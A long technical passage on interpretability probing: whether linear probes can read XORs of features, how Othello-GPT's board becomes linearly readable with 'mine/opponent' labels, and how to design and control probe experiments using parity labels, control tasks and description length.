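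A toy model shows how training on one function can make another readable. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks with one hidden layer to output the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, of which exactly three were active at a time. The main setting had 1,000 hidden ReLU units, too few for each of the 4,950 pairs to have its own. After training, each unit's weights clustered around two values, typically near 0.1 and −0.25.

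For any pair of inputs, the units fall into four groups according to their weights on those two inputs. With an offset of 0.05 and the other inputs ignored, the groups respond as follows.

| Inputs | A: both 0.1 | B: 0.1 and −0.25 | C: −0.25 and 0.1 | D: both −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

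The AND is 4(A − B − C + D). As Newgas points out, other readout weights produce any other truth table from the same units. For XOR, one solution is

(20/3)(B + C − 2D).

A linear probe can recover XOR from the hidden layer, although no one trained the layer on XOR. The readout weights are larger than for AND, up to 13.3 instead of 4, so noise from the other inputs causes more error. In a reply to the post on LLaMA-2, Newgas suggested that this might also be why probes for ordinary features tend not to use the XOR directions.

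In these experiments, when ten or more inputs were active at once, some networks kept their hidden weights at the starting values and relied entirely on the readout, while others learned to output about 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs. Useful computation can therefore be hard to distinguish from random mixing, even in a toy model.

### Computing XORs on purpose

The model might also compute XORs because they are useful. For example, a negated statement is true exactly when the original is false, so its truth value is the XOR of the original's truth value and the presence of "not". Shah suggested that a model might take the XOR of "not" with many properties and use only some of the results. This would explain the XOR of "not" and "Alice", but not the XOR of "true" and "banana", which Marks considered a clearer example of a useless XOR.

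A more general proposal is that early layers compute many combinations of features because they have no information about which ones later layers will need. One reply compared this to reservoir computing, which, like the random-feature model, trains only a readout. If the proposal is right, XORs without a use should disappear when developers prune a model or train it to a very low loss, and deleting them should make the model worse at learning from examples in its prompt. Testing these predictions would help distinguish speculative computation from interference, but the replies did not report a test.

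### Why probes can still transfer

If XOR signals were as strong as the signals for ordinary properties, linear probes should often fail on new data. Suppose a probe learns to detect a property a in data where another property b is always +1. The product ab then equals a on every training example, so the probe has no reason to ignore it. Let the activations contain a with size 1 and ab with size s, along perpendicular directions. The weights with the largest margin are proportional to 1 and s, and the probe's output is

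a(1 + s²) when b = +1, and a(1 − s²) when b = −1.

If s = 1, the output on the new data is 0, and the probe does no better than chance. If s = 1/2, the output falls from 1.25a to 0.75a but keeps the right sign, so accuracy falls only if there is enough noise.

The LLaMA-2 results suggest a small s for "Alice" and "not". When the directions in the activations were ranked by variance, the first was related to "not" and the third to the name, while the XOR became visible only from about the sixth onward. A truth probe that Marks trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's. Transfer from ordinary to negated statements was less reliable, which might reflect a stronger XOR between truth and negation.

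A weak signal fits interference and correlated features well, but the signal could also be weak if the model had learned to compute XORs because they are useful and devoted fewer resources to them than to more useful features. Shah expected both incidental and useful XORs to exist. Determining which kind accounts for the LLaMA-2 results would require experiments that vary the strength and usefulness of the two properties separately.

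### Counting two-way and three-way XORs

Two-way XORs would be weak evidence of feature learning even without the test on the scrambled model. The counting bound for parities allows 5,120 activations to fit all two-way XORs of 100 independent, balanced features, because the 4,950 XORs and the 100 original features take up 5,050 dimensions. The table gives the ceilings on the average R² for different numbers of features.

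| Features | Two-way XORs | Ceiling on average R² | Three-way XORs | Ceiling on average R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | none | 1,140 | none |
| 100 | 4,950 | none | 161,700 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.010 | 166,167,000 | 0.00003 |

The bound is even less restrictive for the city statements. They vary in only three properties by design, so seven suitable directions would make all their parities readable. Capacity does not explain the scrambled model's failure on the XOR, which is an empirical result about that network.

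The strongest version of the claim, that a model makes the XOR of any two readable features readable, requires many more readable features. Each XOR would itself be a readable feature, so XORs of XORs would have to be readable too. Thirteen independent features have 8,191 parities (XORs of one or more features), which is more than 5,120 activations can fit with an R² of 1. Even if the parities only have to be classified perfectly, with output weights of any size, a theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that reading every parity of n bits takes at least 2^(n/2) dimensions. That is about 5,800 for 25 bits, so a layer of LLaMA-2 cannot make all XORs readable for 25 or more independent features.

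These limits assume that the features are balanced. For sparse (rarely active) features, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a layer from which a linear readout can approximately recover the AND of every pair of m inputs. The layer needs about m^(2/3) units, up to logarithmic factors. Each unit detects whether at least two inputs in a random subset are active, and the readout averages the units whose subsets contain both members of the pair. A million inputs form 500 billion pairs but need on the order of 10,000 units, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the inputs can also be read out linearly, so can their XORs, to within the accumulated error. The R² ceilings do not apply because XORs of rare features are correlated with the features themselves. The OR shortcut is highly accurate for rare features for the same reason.

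A language model may therefore represent very many two-way XORs with few resources, especially if its features are sparse. Three-way XORs of balanced features would be a stricter test if the experiment includes enough independent features for the bound to apply.

### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists interpret similar results in recordings from animals as evidence of mixed selectivity, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes as a response to combinations of task variables. If every neuron responded to only one of two binary variables, the average activity in the four conditions would form a parallelogram, with v₃ equal to 0 in the formula above. From a parallelogram, a linear readout can produce 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no labelings of the four conditions, all except the XOR and its opposite. Decoding the XOR therefore shows that the averages span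 three dimensions instead of two.

In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Mattia Rigotti and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to estimate the dimension of activity in the prefrontal cortex. After they enlarged the population of measured neurons by resampling, its activity reached the maximum possible dimension. An equally noisy simulated population, in which each neuron responded to a single variable, did not. High dimension gives later neurons access to many combinations of the variables, including combinations that don't matter in the current task. On this reading, a decodable XOR is a sign of nonlinear mixing in general.

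Silvia Bernardi and colleagues (2020) also tested whether a decoder trained in some conditions works in others, much as the truth probe worked on both Alice's and Bob's statements. A decoder can transfer well even when the XOR is decodable, if v₃ is small compared with v₁ and v₂ but larger than the noise. This seems to have been the case for "Alice" and "not" in LLaMA-2.

The comparison with the brain is limited because the same pattern can have different causes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that no one has measured how much each proposed cause contributes to units in a trained model that respond to several unrelated things. But the neuroscience shows why an XOR can be decodable without serving a purpose of its own.

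The XOR of "Alice" and "not" was readable in the trained model and undetectable in the scrambled one, so training probably made it readable. Training may have done so only by strengthening the signals for names and negation, or by producing units that mix them for other reasons. Comparison with an untrained baseline cannot rule out these explanations or establish that the model learned this XOR because it was useful. The evidence for usefulness would be stronger if this XOR were easier to read than XORs of other pairs whose members are equally readable, and if changing its signal altered the model's output. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) describes a persistent gap in probing studies between the properties researchers can decode and those a model relies on.

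## The board position in a network trained on Othello moves

A network that predicts legal moves in a board game has a use for the board position, whereas a language model has no obvious use for the XOR of a speaker's name and the word "not". In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on lists of Othello moves. They could read the board position from its activations with a nonlinear probe but not with a linear one. A later experiment found that a linear probe works almost perfectly if the labels are "my colour" and "opponent's colour" instead of "black" and "white". The two sets of labels differ by an XOR.

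### The game and the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Four discs start in the centre, and black moves first. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and all trapped discs change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers, 512 activations per layer and about 25 million parameters. It predicts the next move from the list of squares played so far. Li and colleagues gave it no information about the rules or the layout of the board. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on games between expert players, from a collection of about 140,000. The top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17 percent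 for the version trained on expert games and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. Memorization does not explain this performance, because the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02 percent after Li and colleagues removed every game with one of the four possible opening moves from the training set.

### How a square's state depends on earlier moves

The list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied, because discs never leave the board. Colours are harder to work out. In Li and colleagues' notation, letters name rows and numbers name columns, and the game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Suppose Black opens at C5, which turns D5 black. A white reply at C6 turns D5 white again, but a reply at E6 leaves it black. Whether a later move flips D5 depends on the colours of other discs in line with it, and those colours depend on earlier flips.

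A disc always has the colour of the player who last placed or flipped it, because players can flip only each other's discs. The colour resembles a parity, since an even number of flips restores the original colour, but the flips are not independent fair bits.

No known theorem shows that the board position is hard for random features to represent. The theorems on parities assume a different input distribution. The counting bound does not restrict the probe, because the three possible states of 64 squares give at most 128 independent labels and a layer has 512 activations. All the evidence that a network needs training before a probe can read the board is therefore experimental.

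### Probes for black and white

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate across the eight layers.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Training barely helped the linear probe, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

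*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that the nonlinear probe in this experiment might itself have computed the board from a record of the moves. The same kind of probe failed on an untrained network, which is evidence against this. But the comparison is not conclusive, because random layers may scramble the moves, and training could make them easier to read without the network computing any flips. A linear probe that recovered the board would be better evidence, because it could not work out the flips from a plain record of the moves.

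### My colour and the opponent's colour

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found such a probe by changing the labels for each square to "empty", "current player's colour" and "opponent's colour". The table gives the best accuracy across layers for the network trained on random games.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
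|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, opponent's, empty | 99.6% |

For an occupied square, write c = +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Write t = +1 if Black moves next and −1 if White does. The disc belongs to the player about to move exactly when c and t are equal, so the relative label is

m = c·t,

with m = +1 for "mine" and −1 for "opponent's". This is the XOR of the disc's colour and whose turn it is, up to sign. Since t² = 1, it also follows that c = m·t, so converting the relative label back into a colour takes another XOR.

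The table follows square D5 through the opening in which Black plays C5 and White replies at E6.

| Position | Colour of D5 | Next to move | c | t | m = c·t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | white | Black | −1 | +1 | −1, opponent's |
| After C5 | black | White | +1 | −1 | −1, opponent's |
| After E6 | black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1, mine |

Black's move changes the colour of D5 but not its relative label. The relative label changes after White's reply, even though the disc isn't flipped, because it is then Black's turn.

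Suppose the activations have one direction for m and another for t. If the two labels are balanced and independent, the best linear predictor of c from these directions has an R² of 0, as with any two-bit parity. The measured accuracies are consistent with this kind of failure. On average, about 46 percent of squares are empty. If the linear probe for black and white identified all the empty squares, its overall accuracy of 75 percent implies an accuracy of about 54 percent on the occupied ones. The same calculation gives about 62 percent for the best linear probe in Li and colleagues' experiment. Both figures are much closer to the 50 percent expected from guessing than to the scores for the relative labels.

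A nonlinear probe can recover the colour with two ReLU units, because

c = ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1.

The right side is 2 − 1 = 1 if m and t are equal and 0 − 1 = −1 if they differ. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe may therefore have computed only this last step.

Splitting the data by whose turn it is would also have removed the problem. "Mine" always means black when Black is to move and white when White is to move, so a linear probe fitted to only one of these groups would do equally well with either set of labels. The black and white labels caused trouble because one probe had to cover both groups.

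The relative labels suit the network's task because the network predicts moves for both players, as Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the blog post that first reported the result. A move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs between the player's own, so one rule in relative terms covers both sides. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, switching between odd and even places in the list each turn.

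Whether a move is at an odd or even place in the list shows which player made it, unless a player has missed a turn. The list does not mark missed turns. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, used 1,000 random games to measure how missed turns affect the network's predictions. The network's top prediction was legal in 99.94 percent of all positions, but in 98.67 percent of those just after a missed turn.

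A linear probe can therefore fail on a learned representation because of how the researcher defines the label. The probe may score poorly on a label c but well on the product of c and some other readable quantity. In Othello the turn is a natural candidate for that quantity, but in a language model there may be many candidates and little to guide the choice.

### What the untrained baseline leaves out

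In an untrained network, Li and colleagues' linear probe classified 71 to 73 percent of squares correctly, while Nanda and colleagues report 34 to 37 percent. Since always answering "empty" would score about 46 percent, the lower figures suggest a badly fitted probe or a different way of measuring accuracy, and the gap between 35 and 99.6 percent overstates what training added.

Garg compares the probes with a different baseline, computed from the moves without any network. For each square, a classifier receives the move number, whether anyone has played there, which player did so and how long ago. These features describe the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. The classifier is 80 percent accurate for black, white and empty, and 81 percent accurate for the relative labels. It is therefore more accurate than Li and colleagues' probes on an untrained network, which reached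 at most about 75 percent.

Garg's linear probe for black and white scored 74.5 percent on the trained network, below this baseline. Adding the activations to the placement features did not improve a linear probe's accuracy on these labels, but it raised accuracy on the relative labels from 81 to 99 percent. Since the placement features leave out only the effect of flips, the trained activations must contain most of that effect in linear form.

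In Garg's experiment, a nonlinear probe for black and white reached 89 percent accuracy, well below the 98 percent in the earlier papers. Garg attributes the difference to having fewer training examples, about 4,700 positions per square. Choosing labels that match how the network encodes the board can therefore also reduce the amount of training data a probe needs.

The gap between trained and untrained networks shows that training made the board readable, but a causal test is needed to show that the network uses the board to choose moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a network with one layer and one attention head that predicted legal moves about 95 percent of the time. Linear probes recovered the board from it about as well as from the first layer of larger networks, but its predictions did not depend on the board information that the probes found.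 The predictions of a network with four layers and one attention head did depend on that information.

### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested for such dependence by changing the activations. They chose a disc, such as a white one at E6, and used gradient descent to adjust the activations until the nonlinear probe classified it as black. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer because the unedited moves would otherwise bring back the original information. If the network uses the board, it should then predict the moves that are legal on the edited board.

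The error count is the number of illegal moves among the network's top N predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 test cases, the average was 2.68 errors per case without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each illegal move included takes the place of a legal one, so any case with a mistake has at least two errors. With the edit, the predictions therefore matched the legal moves exactly in at least 94 percent of cases.

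A second set of 1,000 cases used positions that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorized move sequences would help little on such boards, so this result is good evidence that the predictions depend on the represented position.

With the relative labels, the edit becomes a single vector addition. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine", "opponent's" or "empty" to the activations at each layer. When they changed a disc's owner this way, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as with the gradient method. When they removed a disc, it fell from 2.73 to 0.02. The edit had to cover enough layers to work. Nanda and colleagues suggest that later layers may otherwise use information left over from earlier ones, or undo the edit.

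The network also linearly represents which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting the direction for one flipped disc lowered the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against the board without that flip. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work by Jennifer Lin and colleagues that traced part of this computation to a unit that responds to a trapping move and updates the colours of the trapped discs. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account, in which the network first updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves.

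That account is incomplete late in the game. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found that the correct set of legal moves was readable at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. It happened even when they checked only whether the squares that make each move legal were readable. When few empty squares remain, most of them may be legal moves, so a simpler rule could be enough to predict them. Edits to the network's representation of the board still worked in the second half of the game, lowering the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. These edits show that the board contributes to the prediction, but the network may also use other methods.

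### How coherent the board is

Later experiments extended the linear result to other networks and games. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports linear board probes and successful edits in a network trained on real chess games, so the result does not depend on training with random synthetic games. *MetaOthello* (2026) finds that linear probes for the relative labels work across several variants of Othello's rules, though somewhat less well when one network learns a mixture of games. According to *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), each linear direction combines one factor for the square with another for the disc's owner, so the directions together are closer to a representation of a single board than to 64 unrelated classifiers.

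Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven types of language model on Othello and found that their internal representations could be closely aligned. They consider this stronger evidence for a board representation than the earlier probes. However, networks trained on the same moves could also have similar representations because they learned the same statistics about which moves occur together. With the full set of random games, the seven models' error rates also rose from below 0.1 percent when they produced one move to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent when they produced two in a row. If each move had independently kept the single-move error rate, the two-move rate would have been below 0.2 percent.

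A network's coherence appears to depend heavily on its training data. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that relies on the board should then allow the same next moves. According to Cao and colleagues, Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on championship games often accepts a move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones made it produce mostly invalid games. The network trained on random games did not have these problems.

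Cao and colleagues take this as a warning that a network can have near-perfect board probes and make legal moves while relying on memorized patterns. But the championship network is an imperfect example, because in Li and colleagues' experiments its best nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4 percent of squares, about six per board, and one in 20 of its top moves was illegal. By comparison, the best linear probe on the random-game network misclassified 0.4 percent of squares, about one in every four boards.

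Cao and colleagues found that even the random-game network gives some probability to illegal moves, and that the total rises during the game, to 7.1 percent at move 58. Its top prediction can still be almost always legal, because the remaining probability can be spread over many other squares.

Deliberately chosen games reveal larger failures. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested chess networks against adversaries that pick legal moves to make the network produce an illegal one. For most networks, at least one adversary succeeded almost every time. Probe accuracy and the results of most board edits are averages over ordinary games, so they don't rule out rare positions in which the represented board is wrong or the network doesn't use it.

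Another test is whether a network still relies on the board when it learns a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) retrained Othello networks on small datasets of randomly generated outputs and examined how they generalized to other games. A network that relied on the board would treat move lists alike if they led to the same position. The networks did not do so consistently, although nearly all their moves had been legal in the original task. This result is compatible with the edits to Othello-GPT, because a network can use the board to predict moves and still have other features that are easier to use when it learns something new.

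## Designing a probe test with a parity label

No theorem limits how well random features can predict an Othello board, and a probe's score on Othello-GPT depends heavily on how researchers define the label. An artificial task avoids both problems. The experimenter can choose a parity that random features cannot efficiently represent, train a network on a task that needs it, and compare that parity with others the task does not need. The design below is hypothetical, and its scores are theoretical limits or predictions, not measurements.

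### A task that needs a known parity

The input consists of 50 independent fair bits. Write A for the parity x₁x₂x₃, B for the parity x₄x₅x₆ and s for the bit x₇, which acts as a switch. The correct output is A when s = +1 and B when s = −1, and the other 43 bits have no effect. As a sum of parities, the output is

y = ½A + ½B + ½sA − ½sB.

For example, suppose bits 1 to 3 are +1, −1 and +1, and bits 4 to 6 are −1, −1 and +1. Then A = −1 and B = +1, so the correct output is −1 if the switch is +1, and +1 if the switch is −1.

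The network has three hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units each. It trains on fresh examples until it is almost always right on new inputs. It can probably learn the task, since Barak and colleagues' much smaller networks learned single three-bit parities among up to 30 bits. A linear probe is then trained to predict A from the activations of the second hidden layer.

Training the network on A alone would make the probe less informative. A network's output is a linear readout of its last hidden layer, so accurate outputs would show that A is readable there. The switch reduces the correlation between the output y and A to ½, so a layer from which a probe can read y perfectly gives an R² of at least 0.25 for A. Only a higher score suggests that the layer contains A separately from the output. A stricter version fits and scores the probe only on inputs with s = −1, where the output equals B and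 is uncorrelated with A.

Any network that solves the task must compute A in some form, but the second layer need not represent A linearly. That layer could pass on the sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and leave the third layer to compute the parity. A probe on the second layer can therefore score low even when the network performs the task perfectly.

### The probe and the number of examples

The probe has 1,000 inputs, so it needs many more than 1,000 examples to avoid fitting noise and to give a reliable score on new data. The table shows the expected R² for a label unrelated to the activations, assuming the activations are Gaussian and the probe has no weight penalty.

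| Examples used for fitting | R² on those examples | R² on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| 50,000 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

Too few examples can also hide a real signal. If the best possible R² for a label is 0.5, a probe fitted to 2,000 examples would score about 0 on new data, while one fitted to 50,000 would score about 0.49. A penalty on the weights reduces the problem, but generating more examples takes almost no effort here. The design therefore uses 50,000 examples for fitting and another 10,000 for testing. There are about 10¹⁵ possible inputs, so the test examples will almost certainly be new to both the network and the probe.

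With this much data, a nonlinear probe could learn the parity itself, because gradient descent needs only about 50², or 2,500, examples (ignoring constants) to find the three relevant bits. Such a probe could succeed on the raw inputs, or on any layer that preserves them, so its success would reveal little about the trained network. The design therefore uses a linear probe, which cannot multiply bits.

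### Controls on the network

The same linear probe trained on the raw inputs should have an R² of 0. A clearly positive R² would mean that the label is easy to predict on these data, perhaps because the bits are not fair and independent. This control rules out the explanation that the probe succeeds by predicting something simple that correlates with A.

Probing an untrained network with the same architecture tests whether 1,000 random features are enough. The counting bound limits their average R² on A to 0.051. The experimenter should still measure the score on several random draws, with nonzero offsets and a penalty tuned separately for each draw. A much higher score would point to a mistake in the setup, such as starting weights that do not treat all the inputs alike.

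Training changes the sizes of the weights as well as their arrangement, and larger weights can make the features more nonlinear. Shuffling the entries of each trained weight matrix keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. After the shuffle, every input bit again has the same chance of receiving a large weight, so the ceiling of 0.051 applies on average. If A is readable in the trained network but not in the shuffled one, the sizes of the weights alone do not explain why A is readable.

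A gentler shuffle is more informative than the full shuffle that Marks used on LLaMA-2. For each input bit separately, it redistributes the first layer's 1,000 weights on that bit among the hidden units. Bits that training made influential stay influential, but the combination of bits in each unit becomes random. This tests whether A could result from random mixing of a few strong bits. The full shuffle may also weaken the signals for the individual bits, which would make its result ambiguous.

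To produce a lazily trained network, the experimenter subtracts the network's initial output from its current output and multiplies the difference by a large factor. The network then learns the task with about 2.05 million fixed features, one for each weight. That is more than the 249,900 parities of three or four bits, so the bound on features doesn't rule out success, though the network may need hundreds of thousands of examples. If it solves the task while the probe's score for A stays near the untrained baseline, training on these labels does not by itself make A readable in the second layer. The probe needs a penalty on its weights here, or it could magnify tiny changes along directions in which the activations hardly vary.

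These controls compare whole networks. To find out which layer matters, the experimenter can also keep the trained first layer and randomize the second, much as Zhong and Andreas combined trained embeddings with random layers.

### Matched labels

Of the 20 three-bit parities of bits 1 to 6, the task needs only A and B. The other 18, such as x₁x₂x₄ and x₁x₅x₆, are the best matched labels for A because they have the same degree and use bits that matter equally to the output.

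Suppose training merely strengthened these six bits and the later weights mixed them at random. All functions of six bits span only 64 dimensions, so 1,000 units could easily make every one of them readable. The R² for A might rise from below 0.051 to nearly 1, but x₁x₂x₄ would be just as readable, so the rise would not show that the network had learned to represent A in particular. If the network had built features specifically for A and B, A would score much higher than x₁x₂x₄. The gap between A and its matched labels would therefore distinguish the two cases, even if the gap between trained and untrained networks were the same in both.

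Matched labels also allow a statistical test. If the network treats the six bits alike, apart from random differences in its starting weights, the probability that A is more readable than all 18 unneeded parities is at most 1/10. The probability that this happens in each of three independently trained networks is at most 1/1,000. The probe for this test should use only inputs with s = −1, so that the output doesn't give A an advantage.

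Parities of the 43 unused bits are less useful for comparison because the counting bound keeps their average R² low in any layer of 1,000 units, trained or not. A high score for A will therefore always be well above their average, even if the score comes from random mixing of six strong bits.

The matched labels cannot show whether the network represents A in particular or has only grouped the right bits. Some units might respond to the sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with different offsets, which would let a probe read every function of that sum. These functions include A and also x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, which the task does not require. If a probe reads this second function as accurately as it reads A, the network has learned which bits belong together, but the layer may not represent their parity in particular.

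### Control tasks

Researchers probing language models faced a similar problem, since a successful probe might have learned the task instead of finding the answer in the representation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this with labels that have no linguistic meaning. For part-of-speech tagging, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary one random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn this task only by memorizing each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

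They applied this to ELMo, a recurrent language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 percentage points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorization. Smaller hidden layers and suitable weight decay reduced the problem, as did fewer training examples in the case of tagging. Dropout, the most common remedy at the time, did not reduce it consistently.

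Selectivity also differed between networks on which probes had almost the same accuracy. A linear probe tagged 96.3 percent of words correctly from an untrained recurrent network, with a selectivity of 20.6, and 96.6 percent from ELMo's second layer, with a selectivity of 31.4. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognizing individual words. Probes on trained and untrained networks may therefore reach the same accuracy in different ways.

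Random labels would be a poor control for the parity design because inputs almost never repeat, so a probe could not apply memorized labels to new inputs. Matched parities test whether the layer makes the needed parity easier to read than similar ones, while control tasks mainly test how much a probe can memorize.

Accuracy on random labels depends on the representation as well as the probe. If word identity is easy to read from the representation, an arbitrary tag assigned to each word is also easy to read. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) studies a method that replaces the usual probe with prompting. The method reached 74.48 percent accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones, although it appeared highly selective in the paper's other tests. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a representation contains nothing useful for a random task.

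### Information and description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues argue against preferring simple probes. If the aim is to measure how much information a representation contains about a label, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. Instead of control tasks, they use control functions, which simplify the representation, for example by replacing each word's contextual vector with one that depends only on the word. Simplifying a representation cannot add information about the label, so the information lost in this example is what the context contributed.

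Applied to the parity design, this argument gives the same result for every network. The 50 input bits determine A, so any layer that preserves bits 1 to 3 contains full information about A, whether or not the network has been trained. Training cannot add information that the inputs lack, but it can change how easily a probe extracts A. The objection is correct about measuring information, but the parity design measures ease of extraction, which requires a restricted probe.

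*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomizing the labels and randomizing the representations are equivalent ways to control a probe. This result does not show that matched parities and an untrained network are interchangeable as controls, because matched parities are not random labels.

Description length offers a way to measure ease of extraction without fixing the probe's size in advance. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations. The sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. In their online version, the sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels without compression. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to compress the next block, and retrain on everything sent so far. With K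 possible labels, the total length is

t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(next block),

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe gives to the next block of labels after training on the first i blocks. A probe that learns from few examples yields a short code. A second version counts the cost of transmitting the probe's weights explicitly, and it gave similar results.

The table shows the scores of a large nonlinear probe on ELMo's layers, with code lengths in thousands of bits.

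| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the real tags had a much shorter code. The real tags follow regularities that the probe can learn from few examples, while it must learn each word's random tag separately.

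Measuring code length would let the parity design include a nonlinear probe. On an untrained network, such a probe might need thousands of examples to find the relevant bits, and until then each label would add about one bit to the code. On a layer with a strong direction for A, it would need far fewer examples. Both probes might be perfectly accurate after 50,000 examples, but the one trained on that layer would produce a much shorter code.

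Selectivity remains a common check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, presents it as a way to tell whether a probe's score reflects the representation or the probe's own capacity. Some researchers now design controls for the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Because early positions succeed more often, a probe could score well by detecting only position. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

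*Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (Chandrasekhar and Melnyk, 2026) projects the activations onto 256 fixed random directions instead of fitting a probe to the label. It tracks how strongly these projections relate, during training, to how difficult each example would be for the finished network. This relationship grew stronger in two regression tasks but stayed near its initial level in image classification. Like reverse R², a random projection mostly reflects whatever accounts for a large share of the activations' variance. It could therefore miss a parity that a fitted linear probe recovers perfectly from one low-variance direction.

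### Labels from natural language

For a network trained on text, it would be convenient to have a natural label with the same properties as a parity. One way to look for such a label is to measure sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each flip the label if changed alone. A k-bit parity has a sensitivity of k on every input. The majority of three bits has a sensitivity of 0 when all the bits agree and 2 otherwise, which averages to 1.5 over the eight possible inputs.

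For a label of +1 or −1 on independent fair bits, average sensitivity is the sum of the squared weights in the label's parity expansion, each multiplied by the degree of its parity (the number of bits in it). A label with low average sensitivity therefore has little of its variance at high degree. For the majority of three bits, the average sensitivity is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5. The switch task has two terms of degree 3 and two of degree 4, each with a squared weight of ¼, so its average sensitivity is 3.5.

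Changing a single word in a sentence often produces nonsense because the words depend on each other. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) therefore use block sensitivity in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*. They divide a text into separate groups of words, replace one group at a time with plausible alternatives, measure how much the label varies for each group, and add up the results. Block sensitivity is the largest such sum over all ways of dividing the text.

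To estimate it, they drew ten replacements for each group from a language model and labelled most of the results with RoBERTa, a strong classifier. They examined only some of the possible groups, so their values are lower bounds. In sentiment classification, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scored 0.93, because they found only one group whose replacement could make the review negative. The phrase "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior" had three such groups and scored 1.88.

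Among 15 tasks, sentiment and other simple text classification tasks had low sensitivity, mostly below three. The highest averages were for RTE, which asks whether one text implies another, MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, and WSC, which asks what a pronoun refers to. The difference between RTE and sentiment classification also appeared with human labels. On more sensitive tasks, a simple classifier on averaged word vectors beat guessing the most common label by a smaller margin (correlation −0.71). RoBERTa's improvement over guessing had no such relation to sensitivity.

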